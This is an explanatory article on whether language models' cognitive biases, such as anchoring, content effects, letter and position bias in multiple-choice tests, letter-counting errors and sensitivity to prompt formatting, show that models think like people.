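# Language model biases that people do not share, and what they show about shared cognition

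## Why a model's biases are taken as evidence about how it thinks

A language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with some further training. In recent years researchers have given these models the tests that psychologists use on people, and the models have made many of the same mistakes. Some researchers take this as a sign of shared cognition, meaning that models and people behave alike because similar processes or representations lie behind the behaviour. But models also make mistakes that people seldom make, which may be evidence that the underlying processes differ. Whether cognition is shared matters to psychologists who would like to use models as stand-ins for human subjects, and to anyone who hopes that a system trained on human writing will end up with something like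 human values.

### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the network does not handle words directly. It reads and writes tokens, which are sometimes whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

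P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1})

An autoregressive language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After "To be or not to", for example, a decent model puts most of the probability on "be". To produce a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the result.

Most of the learning happens in pretraining. Developers run the network over websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The network picks up whatever helps with prediction, rather than being programmed with grammar, logic or what people tend to believe. After pretraining, it is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions, so developers train it further on sample conversations, and then on responses that people have ranked, to make helpful, honest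 and harmless answers more likely.

Reasoning models get one more round of training, in which they learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This lets them solve problems that a model cannot solve in a single pass. (The written steps need not be a faithful record of how the answer came about. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.)

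A model's training objective does not fully describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for overlooking this and concluding that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. To find out how a model works, researchers have to study the trained network itself or its behaviour. Mistakes are a useful part of that behaviour because a question usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones.

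### Two mistakes that people and models share

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from good reasoning, meaning that the errors lean in one direction and do not cancel out over many trials. The idea owes most to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who proposed in the 1970s that people rely on mental shortcuts, or heuristics. As the philosopher David Thorstad recounts in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the two had trouble showing which shortcut a person had used, since many processes can lead to the same judgement. So they looked for the peculiar error that each shortcut ought to produce. Because that error was specific and otherwise unexpected, finding it was evidence that the person had used the shortcut. Researchers use the same method when they find a human bias in a model and draw conclusions about the model's processing.

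One well-studied bias concerns logic. Many people who are told that all students read, and that some people who read write essays, wrongly conclude that some students write essays. Far fewer make the same mistake when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", because the conclusion that some students are professors is hard to believe. People reason more accurately when the subject matter happens to support the logic, which psychologists call a content effect.

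In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested five models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, for the same effect. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and in 2023 they gave the same problems to several hundred people. On arguments like the one about students, the people and every model were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one.

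The team also used the Wason selection task, in which one must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is about drinking age and the cards show drinks and ages. The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant.

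People and models were alike in more than their average scores. On the arguments about students and the like, the models tended to struggle with the same problems as people, and their confidence was higher on problems that people answered quickly. On the Wason task, the wrong answers differed somewhat. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less and more often picked a card like the F, which the rule doesn't apply to. Lampinen and colleagues note that some of this difference shrinks when the models are scored another way, so it is weak evidence of a different process.

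The other bias is anchoring, the pull of a number that a person has just seen on the estimate that the person then makes. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment people watched a wheel stop at 10 or at 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, although a wheel knows nothing about the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, reran this on six small models, the oldest of them GPT-2, and then changed the questions and the numbers in case the models had met the famous version in training. For each whole percentage i from 0 to 100 the experiment recorded the probability p_i that the model gave to that answer, and compared the averages:

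shift = Σ i·p_i (after the high number) − Σ i·p_i (after the low number)

The shift was mostly positive, as in people, but its size varied a good deal between models.

Studies disagree on whether stronger models are less prone to anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over prices and found that opening numbers swayed them as they sway people, though the effect was weaker in reasoning models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, contrasts that result with work by Lou and Sun, in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to reason step by step or ignore the number. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched models that do not reason at length, and found the reasoning models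 no less biased across 30 test items. It also found that, on average, the models' answers leaned in the opposite direction from human biases, except on anchoring.

The statement that models have human biases is too loose to use unless it specifies a bias, a model and a date. Large comparisons support this. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of answers fit a human bias, and Stamatogiannakis, Ghodsinia and colleagues (2025), in *How human is the machine?*, found biases that are weaker, stronger or reversed in models.

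### From the same error to the same process

The argument is that if people and models show the same bias, something like the mental process that produces it in people probably operates in models too. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) suggests that this process could be relying on associations learned from experience, which would lead people and models into many of the same errors. Lampinen and colleagues are more careful, and treat the parallels as a reason to ask whether the processes are alike.

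How good the inference is depends on a ratio:

P(model shows X | same process) ÷ P(model shows X | different process)

How strongly a shared bias suggests that a model thinks like people depends mainly on how easily a quite different process could produce the same error. If models would very likely show the bias even without thinking like people, the bias is about as likely either way and is hardly evidence of shared cognition.

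Even in people, an error is weaker evidence of the process behind it than it seems. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people in the wheel experiment started from the number on the wheel and adjusted too little. Thorstad points out that for two decades, studies that traced people's reasoning in such experiments found no sign of this. People do seem to adjust from a starting point in a few other cases, such as when they work out the year of George Washington's election by starting from 1776. If an error has several possible causes in people, finding it in a model is not enough to identify one of them as the cause.

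One rival explanation is that models copy people's biases, because they learn to predict text that contains people's biased judgements. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offer the most direct evidence, from GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people prefer, for example, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference does not show that people favour Tenits, since 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. The models nevertheless favoured Tenits in their own choices.

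In another of their studies, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The three papers put the average weight of a loss, relative to a gain, at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models' own loss aversion followed the paper they had read, even though the text described loss aversion as a bias. However, Yechiam and Tarabeih put the human pattern into the prompt, and in the loss-aversion study they also instructed the models to use only the information provided. Their results show that models will copy a pattern in the prompt, even one that comes with a warning. This makes it more plausible that other biases are copied from training text, but it doesn't show that they are.

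(Copying is also less of an alternative than it first appears. Lampinen and colleagues remark that people pick up some of their own habits of reasoning by imitating other people.)

Thorstad takes the opposite approach, which he calls vindicatory because it tries to show that an apparent bias was a reasonable response. Suppose a person reads the Wason card task as a question about whether Ds and 3s go together at all. The person must then find out whether a D always comes with a 3, so that P(3 | D) = 1, or makes no difference, so that P(3 | D) = P(3). The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that if both features are rare, turning the D and the 3, the cards that people pick, reduces uncertainty the most. Many anchors can be explained in a similar way. A buyer who offers more for a house with a higher asking price is using relevant information, since the asking price is some evidence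 of its value.

If that is right, a bias that appears in very different systems looks less like a mistake, because systems with little in common are more likely to reach the same sensible answer than to make the same error. But then their agreement reflects the problem and is not evidence that they solve it in the same way. A slide rule and a pocket calculator, for example, agree on the product of two numbers but compute it differently.

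The vindication does not cover every case. A number from a roulette wheel seems to carry no information about the United Nations, so Jhang's anchoring test presents the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A system that uses information sensibly should respond to the label. Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a summary for general readers, himself accepts one humanlike bias in models as real and undesirable. Models lean one way when a choice between two health programmes is described in terms of lives saved and the other way when it is described in terms of deaths, though the programmes are the same.

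### Behaviour, mechanism, concepts and values

"Models are like us" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

Shared *behaviour* means the same answers and errors under the same conditions. Shared *mechanism* means that similar internal steps produce them. The gap between the two is open to experiment, because a theory of the human mechanism usually predicts more than the bias itself. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested such a prediction on 12 models with choices between a standard and a premium product. On the theory they used, a shopper values a product at

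α_Q × quality − α_P × price

and the setting changes the two weights. A shopper who is buying a treat cares more about quality and less about price. Hints of this kind moved the models' choices in the human direction, and strongly: the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product. But when the researchers varied prices and qualities to estimate the weights, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and hint showed both changes that the theory predicts. The choices looked human and the weighing behind them mostly did not. This counts against a shared mechanism only as far as the theory is right about people, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports a similar split. Models that had instructions to act like people reproduced human biases, but in most cases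 not the way those biases change when people are under mental load.

A model can solve a problem differently from people without solving it worse. It could, for example, add numbers by a method no person uses and still be able to add. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model has not really solved a problem unless it solved it the way a person would.

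Shared *concepts* means that a model sorts the world roughly as people do, so that its internal category for "bird" or "promise" covers about the same cases and is closely related to about the same other categories. Shared *values* means that the same things count for and against an action. People can easily share concepts without sharing values. A good con artist, for example, has to understand honesty in fine detail but does not value it.

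That last gap is the important one for AI safety, because humanlike biases do not by themselves show that a model has absorbed human values. Some people hope that training on human text will pass on those values, so that developers do not have to write them in by hand. The biases seem to support this hope, since nobody set out to teach models to misjudge syllogisms, and if training passed on even our quirks, perhaps it passed on what we care about too. But the biases are direct evidence only of behaviour, and inferring shared values from them requires evidence that the model also has humanlike mechanisms or concepts. The biases do not provide that evidence if the model is only copying what people write about familiar situations, and such a model may behave very differently in a situation nobody has written about.

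### Biases that people do not share

A non-human bias is a systematic error or lean in a model that people do not show under comparable conditions. One example would be favouring an answer because it is labelled A, whatever the answer says, if people do not do the same. Such biases are informative because the model cannot easily have copied them from human habits in its training text, although some other regularity in the text might have the same effect. They also show that models and people differ somewhere in how they get from a question to an answer, but not where. The difference could be deep, in how the model stores facts, or superficial, in how it reports an answer that it reached in a fairly human way.

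How much can be learned from a bias about the way a model thinks depends on what causes the bias, particularly whether it comes from next-token prediction, later training on human rankings, or the design of the test. It also depends on whether people lack the bias. People have many odd habits with lists, letters and wording, so a researcher who has not run the same test on people is only guessing that they would pass.

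A bias's value as evidence also depends on whether it persists in the models of 2025 and 2026. Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla and GPT-3.5, while by the autumn of 2026 Jhang was testing GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8. An error that disappeared between those generations may have been a weakness of early models, in which case it is weak evidence of how language models in general differ from people.

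## Choosing an answer by its letter or its place in the list

When a language model takes a multiple-choice test, its score can depend on where the right answers happen to stand. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed this with MMLU, a standard test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They rearranged the options so that every right answer stood at the same letter. LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, scored 53.1 per cent on the original test, 68.2 per cent when the answer was always A, and 41.2 per cent when it was always D. GPT-3.5 was steadier, but still ranged from 60.9 per cent at D to 74.2 per cent at C. (A person would soon notice that the answer was always A. The models could not, because they saw each question on its own.)

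Two biases could cause this. Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list, while label bias is a preference for an option because of its letter or symbol. They are hard to tell apart on an ordinary test, since A always comes first.

### How a model picks a letter

The tester gives the model a text with the question, the four options with their letters, and the word "Answer:" at the end. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The tester looks up the probabilities of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. If the model's owner keeps the probabilities private, the tester takes the first letter the model writes.

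In this procedure, the model can choose a letter without first settling on an answer. The content of the options raises the probability of the letter next to the most plausible one, but the letters also have probabilities that don't depend on the content, and these need not be equal. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions as one possible reason that "A" may be a more common token in English than "D". Token frequency can't fully explain the differences, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among LLaMA models of different sizes, although all of them had learned from the same text.

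One way to measure a model's lean towards certain letters is to count how often it picks each one. On 1,000 questions with 250 right answers at each letter, LLaMA-30B answered A 34.6 per cent of the time and D 15.8 per cent, while GPT-3.5 answered C most often. Counting is misleading if a test has more right answers at some letters than at others, so Zheng and colleagues preferred to compare accuracy. They calculated the model's accuracy separately for the questions with right answers at each letter, then took the standard deviation of those accuracies, which is close to zero for a model with no lean.

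Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measured models' preference for certain places in a list. They told models thousands of times to choose one of several options that were only random letters, with no question to answer. No option was correct, so the places a model chose most often were the ones it favoured. In a separate test on MMLU, they put the right answers only in places that Claude 3 Haiku tended to avoid, and its accuracy fell from 67.0 to 53.3 per cent.

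### Is it the letter or the place?

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate label bias from position bias in two ways. First they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter now appeared in every position, so a preference for certain positions should no longer have shown up as a preference for certain letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the measure of bias barely moved, from 5.5 to 5.1. Then they removed the letters and had the model answer with the option's wording, and the measure fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias was the main cause, and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

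The results were less clear for other models. LLaMA-30B kept a marked lean even without letters. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the lean on two of the three tests, as though letter and place had had opposite effects. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) found something similar when models write test questions. The models put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters.

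Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on 11 models and called it inconclusive because its effect on bias varied so widely between models. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no familiar order, such as a section sign and a Cyrillic letter, and shuffled those. The models still favoured particular symbols, so label bias seems to be real. But their preferences changed unpredictably from one arrangement to the next, and the team could not tell how much came from the symbol and how much from its position.

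Removing the letters is also an imperfect test because it changes both the list the model reads and the form of its answer. Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models the same text, letters included, but scored each option by the probability of its wording rather than its letter. The lean was generally smaller, so at least part of it probably arises when the model has to express its choice as a letter, rather than when it reads the list.

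### Dividing the lean out

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, which works even if nobody knows whether the letter or the place is to blame. They assume that the probability a model gives to a letter is a product of two things:

P(letter) = prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter) ÷ Z

The prior is the model's bias towards that letter and its usual place in the list. The belief is the plausibility the model assigns to the option's content. Z is the number that makes the four probabilities add up to 1.

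Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra. The tester asks four times and moves every city along by one letter each time. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sydney 54.5% | Melbourne 13.6% | Perth 9.1% | Canberra 22.7% |
| Second | Melbourne 20.0% | Perth 15.0% | Canberra 50.0% | Sydney 15.0% |
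| Third | Perth 15.4% | Canberra 57.7% | Sydney 23.1% | Melbourne 3.8% |
| Fourth | Canberra 62.5% | Sydney 28.1% | Melbourne 6.3% | Perth 3.1% |
| Geometric mean | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| Estimated prior | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

In the first order, the model wrongly answers Sydney. To estimate the prior, the tester takes the geometric mean of each column by multiplying its four numbers and taking the fourth root. Each city appears once at each letter, so the model's beliefs about the cities affect all four means equally, and any differences between the means come from the letters and their places. Scaling the means to add up to 100 per cent gives the prior.

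The tester then divides the first row by the prior. Sydney gets 54.5 ÷ 40 = 1.36, Melbourne 13.6 ÷ 30 = 0.45, Perth 9.1 ÷ 20 = 0.45 and Canberra 22.7 ÷ 10 = 2.27. Scaled to add up to 100 per cent, these become 30, 10, 10 and 50, so the corrected answer is Canberra.

Asking every question four times takes a lot of compute, so Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior on a small sample, such as 5 per cent of the questions, and use the average for the rest. This worked reasonably well even when the sample and the remaining questions came from different subjects. The answers that changed were mostly those the model had little confidence in, which makes sense because a modest bias can only change a choice that is already close.

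The correction assumes that an option's position affects the model's answer only through a fixed prior. If a model made less use of the content of later options, for example, dividing by that prior would not fully correct for position.

Jeong and colleagues instead rearrange the test so that right answers appear more often in the places a model avoids. The chance of putting the right answer in a given place is proportional to 1/p, where p is the model's lean towards that place. With the prior from the example, a model that knew nothing and followed its lean would score about 19 per cent, compared with exactly 25 per cent if the right answers were spread evenly. So a lean doesn't inflate a guessing model's score on a balanced test, and this method pushes that score below chance.

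### The lean in newer models

Most of these results concern models from 2023 and 2024. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight newer ones, from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights, to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. They ran all of MMLU four times, with every right answer at A, then B, then C, then D, and measured the gap:

gap = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

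They also ran a sample of the questions in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for six of the models. In the last two columns, the models were told to think step by step before answering.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, direct answer after five solved examples | English, reasoning first | Largest gap in another language, reasoning first |
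|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

The gap of 56.9 points comes from the smallest model, when it saw five solved examples before each question. Without those examples, the same model had a gap of 15.3 points. Li and colleagues point out that the right answers in such examples may not be evenly spread over the letters, so the prompt itself can add a bias. Gaps of one or two points mean little, because the measure subtracts the lowest of four scores from the highest, and chance alone will put that difference somewhat above zero.

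Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less of this bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst in English, but above that size the bias does not fall steadily. When the models answered directly, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than the smaller and older DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap also varied by language. GPT-5.2's was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, slightly more than Qwen3-1.7B's. DeepSeek-V4's varied least, staying between 1.5 and 3.4 points in all five languages.

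Written reasoning reduced the lean more consistently than model size did, at least in English. Zheng's formula suggests a reason. Once a model has written that the capital is Canberra, it is almost certain of that option, so the prior has little effect. If the model in the example gave Canberra a belief of 97 per cent and each other city 1 per cent, the letter D would still get about 92 per cent of the probability despite its low prior. But in 2023, telling GPT-3.5 to reason in writing did little, and its lean on MMLU only fell from 5.5 to 4.5 on Zheng's measure. Reasoning models seem to do better still. DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned less with its reasoning mode on, and Li and colleagues describe such models as almost immune.

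Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gives some support to this. Ku tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from an American law-school admission test, and shuffling the options changed no model's accuracy by as much as one point. This is limited evidence, because most of the models got over 97 per cent right, which leaves little room for a preference for certain letters or positions to affect the score. Such a preference would also lower accuracy by about the same amount before and after shuffling if the right answers were evenly spread both times. Two small models that got only about 60 per cent right provide better evidence. Between a quarter and a third of their answers changed between right and wrong after the shuffle, yet Ku found no significant preference for any letter.

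A document's position in a long input also affects accuracy. Li and colleagues summarise work in which GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when the only document with the answer was in the middle of a long input. They repeated the test with 20 documents, and most models still did best when the right document was near the beginning or the end. But the gap between the best and worst positions was much smaller. In English it was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, and the largest gap in any language was 9.8.

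This pattern resembles people's tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best. But people forget the middle of a list because it is no longer in front of them, whereas the model has the whole input available when it answers. A fairer comparison is with a person who has all 20 documents on the desk and can look back at them. They might also skim the middle ones, but out of boredom or haste rather than because of limited memory.

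### Whether people do the same

People's answers depend on the order of the options. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analysed an experiment in a large American survey. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, and asked which three were most desirable in a child. About a third saw the list in reverse order. The share of people who chose honesty as one of their three was 65.7 per cent when it was third on the card and 48.4 per cent when it was eleventh. The share who chose good manners fell from 26.4 to 10.1 per cent when it moved from first place to last.

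Krosnick and Alwin explain this partly by satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. People also think more about early options, because by the time they reach the later ones their minds are busy with what they have already read. The theory predicts a larger effect in people who find the task harder, and in the survey the effect was larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. The theory also predicts that people will lean towards later options when an interviewer reads the list aloud, because listeners have the most time to think about the last one.

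Voters behave similarly when they have little information. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* lists several American studies. In one, by Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick, the order of names made a substantial difference in 48 per cent of 118 minor races in Ohio in 1992. Another estimated that George W. Bush gained almost 10 points in California in 2000 from being listed first instead of last. That estimate is disputable, because a study of California elections from 1978 to 2002, in which a lottery set the order of names, found no detectable effect on major-party candidates in general elections, though being first was worth a few points in primaries.

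Surveys and elections have no right answers, so exams are a closer match for MMLU. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found in *Guess where* that people answering a single, isolated test question prefer the middle options to the outer ones by up to three or four to one. People who write questions put the right answer in the middle at a similar rate. When Tang and colleagues had models write questions, Gemini 3 Pro also put too many right answers at B and C, which it could have learned from human tests. But Llama-3.1-8B favoured A, so models don't simply copy the human habit.

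Evidence on the effect of position is thinner for exam questions that people can answer. Lions, Dartnell and colleagues (2023), in *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items*, describe decades of research on this effect as inconclusive, but their own evidence from a national test supports it. Alzahrani and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that reordering the choices can change human performance, but usually not by much.

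### What people seem to lack

People share the basic tendency to favor an answer for its letter or its place in the list. They also show it under partly similar conditions, since both people and models are most easily swayed when the content gives them little reason to prefer one option.

People and models differ more in which options they favour. People's preferences depend on the task, usually for an identifiable reason. Choosing the first option on a card saves effort, for example, and test writers hide the correct answer in the middle. Models' preferences vary a good deal from one model to another. LLaMA-30B mostly favoured A and B across several tests and GPT-3.5 favoured B and C, while some of the models in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* avoided D. Nobody has a good explanation for why a given model favours particular options. Later training may contribute.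 *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found position biases in five reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. But LLaMA-30B never had that kind of training, so such training cannot be the only source.

Early models showed a much larger bias than people do. Llama 2 7B got 66.4 per cent of MMLU questions right when the correct answer was always A and 23.4 per cent when it was always D. A gap of 43 points would be very surprising in people who were trying to answer correctly. The survey effects of up to 17 points are not a fair comparison, because respondents were choosing from a list of 13 good qualities with no correct choice. By 2026 the difference in size between the models' bias and people's had mostly disappeared for strong models in English, but not for small models or for GPT-5.2 in Chinese.

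The best candidate for a non-human bias is therefore label bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its letter. Choosing by letter does not save a person effort, as choosing the first acceptable option does. People probably lack this bias, but the human studies above do not establish that, because they vary an option's position and not its letter, and the middle options that guessers prefer are usually also labeled B and C. To test this, researchers could give people the lists that Zheng and Alzahrani gave to models, with the letters out of order or replaced by rare symbols.

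Label bias is fairly good evidence that models and people report answers differently, but even if people passed that test easily, it would be weak evidence that the two arrive at answers differently. A person normally chooses an option and then reads off its letter, whereas a model that answers directly has to produce the letter in one step, and much of the bias seems to arise in that step. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it too can choose the option before the letter, and most of the bias disappears.

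## Changing the answer when only the formatting changes

Several details in a prompt should make no difference to the answer, such as the letter in front of an option, the colon after the word "Answer", a double space, capital letters and typing errors. People barely notice most of these, but in one test from 2023, removing the colons from a prompt raised a model's accuracy from 4 per cent to 83 per cent.

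### What a space changes for a model

Before a model can process a text, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens. Most tokenizers get their list of tokens by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare or misspelled words stay in pieces. A space or a capital letter is a character like any other, so the same word can split in different ways. A typical tokenizer might treat "strawberry" like this:

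| Where the word stands | Tokens |
|---|---|
| After a space | "(space)strawberry" |
| At the very start of a text | "str", "aw", "berry" |

The model receives a number for each token instead of its letters. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the word has two r's. A model can learn this only from its training text, such as passages where people spell words out. It also has to learn that "Answer:" and "ANSWER:" mean the same thing, because they arrive as different numbers.

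### Counting letters

For a few years, the best-known silly mistake of language models was miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on many such questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters. GPT-4o counted correctly 89 per cent of the time, and the seven models averaged 77 per cent.

The usual explanation is that tokens hide the letters, but the evidence is mixed. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) had open models count the characters in English words. When the models answered directly, accuracy fell from 97.7 per cent for words of one token to 46.2 per cent for words of six or more. But words with more tokens tend to be longer, and longer words are harder to count anyway. Uzan and Pinter found almost no correlation between the number of tokens and correct letter counts (−0.05 on average). Accuracy correlated more strongly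 with the length of the word (−0.21) and how often the letter occurred (−0.31). Tokens mattered more when a model had to find a letter's position in a word. GPT-4o did worse at this when the letter was inside a long token.

Better evidence for the usual explanation comes from random strings of letters, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces than English words. Larni and colleagues compared models' accuracy on random strings and words across several tasks, mostly matching them for length. They found 25 clear differences, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of them. If unfamiliar text were causing the models' difficulty, they should have done better on the words.

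Tokens only partly explain these errors. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested small open models that did little better than chance when the right count was one, two or three. The team trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity and found information about the right count in the early and middle layers, so the models had picked up a good deal about the letters inside tokens. A few components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the right answer.

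Written reasoning helps with such tasks, but not always. Larni and colleagues asked models for the lengths of words. When the models reasoned first, they were right for every one-token word and for 75 per cent of words of six or more tokens. But one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 95.2 per cent of palindrome questions correctly without reasoning and only 88.6 per cent with it. These were open models with at most 32 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

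Chatbots that many people use still fail at counting letters. In April 2026 the ChatGPT app's official account announced that it could now count the r's in "strawberry", and TechRadar (2026) reported that it still failed on "cranberry". Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video from September in which ChatGPT's voice mode insists that "seventeen" has three e's, even after spelling the word aloud. (According to an OpenAI employee, the voice mode was running an older model than GPT-6.)

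People make a milder version of this mistake. Many readers who try to count every f in a sentence miss the ones in "of", probably because they read such a common word as a unit. But few people would still say that a word has three e's after spelling it out with four.

Letter counting is weak evidence that models think differently from people, because models and people receive such different inputs. Someone who had learned English only by ear would also struggle to say how many r's are in "strawberry", but that would not show that they reason differently from other people.

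### How much formatting mattered in 2023

Different inputs are a less satisfying excuse when the task has nothing to do with letters. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how far formatting alone could change a model's score. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and kept the instructions, the solved examples and the questions the same. Then they varied the layout according to fixed rules, which allowed them to change:

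- the mark after a field's name, such as a colon or a dash
- the spaces and line breaks between fields
- the capitals in the field names
- the numbering of items, such as A and B or I and II

For each task they drew 10 of the possible formats at random and calculated

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The models were three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. Larger models had the problem too. In a wider search over 320 formats, Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and GPT-3.5 one of 6.4, with a maximum of 56. (A search over more formats will generally find a larger spread, so these medians are not comparable with the 7.5.)

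Sometimes one small change was enough. Each row below is a different task:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after "passage" and "answer" removed | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Spaces after "input::" and "output::" removed | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" put in small letters | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| "Passage" and "Answer" put in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

In the task with the colons, the model had to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage was about. Random guessing would give 25 per cent, so a score of 4.3 per cent means the colon format pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

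There was little pattern to which formats worked. Lowercase letters helped in one task and capitals in another, and a format that suited one model was only slightly more likely to suit another. Sclar and colleagues also measured how often accuracy rose or fell steadily across a series of three formats, each one small change away from the last. It did so about a third of the time, as one would expect if the three were in random order. The formats were not clear or unclear in general, the way bad handwriting makes an exam harder for almost everyone who has to read it.

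### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A test can also make a model look more erratic than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and the form of the answer. Multiple-choice answers are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers. Scored this way, Gemma 2 got between 25 and 90 per cent of a set of science questions right, depending on the template. When Gemma instead wrote its answers freely and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged them, Gemma's average rose to 90 per cent and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

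The usual scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to A, B, C and D as its next word, fails when the model would have given the right answer in a form the tester did not expect. If the model is about to write "The answer is (2)", it gives nearly all the probability to "The", and the tiny probabilities left for the four letters may have little to do with its choice.

This probably explains part of the spread that Sclar and colleagues found, since they too mostly compared the probabilities of permitted answers. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because their prompts contained solved examples that showed the model what an answer should look like, and the spread was even larger when they scored what the model wrote. Hua and colleagues also tested newer models, all trained to follow instructions, and did not focus on colons and spaces. *A Single Character can Make or Break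 Your LLM Evals*, a paper from October 2025, reports that changing only the character that separates solved examples can still change accuracy by 30 points.

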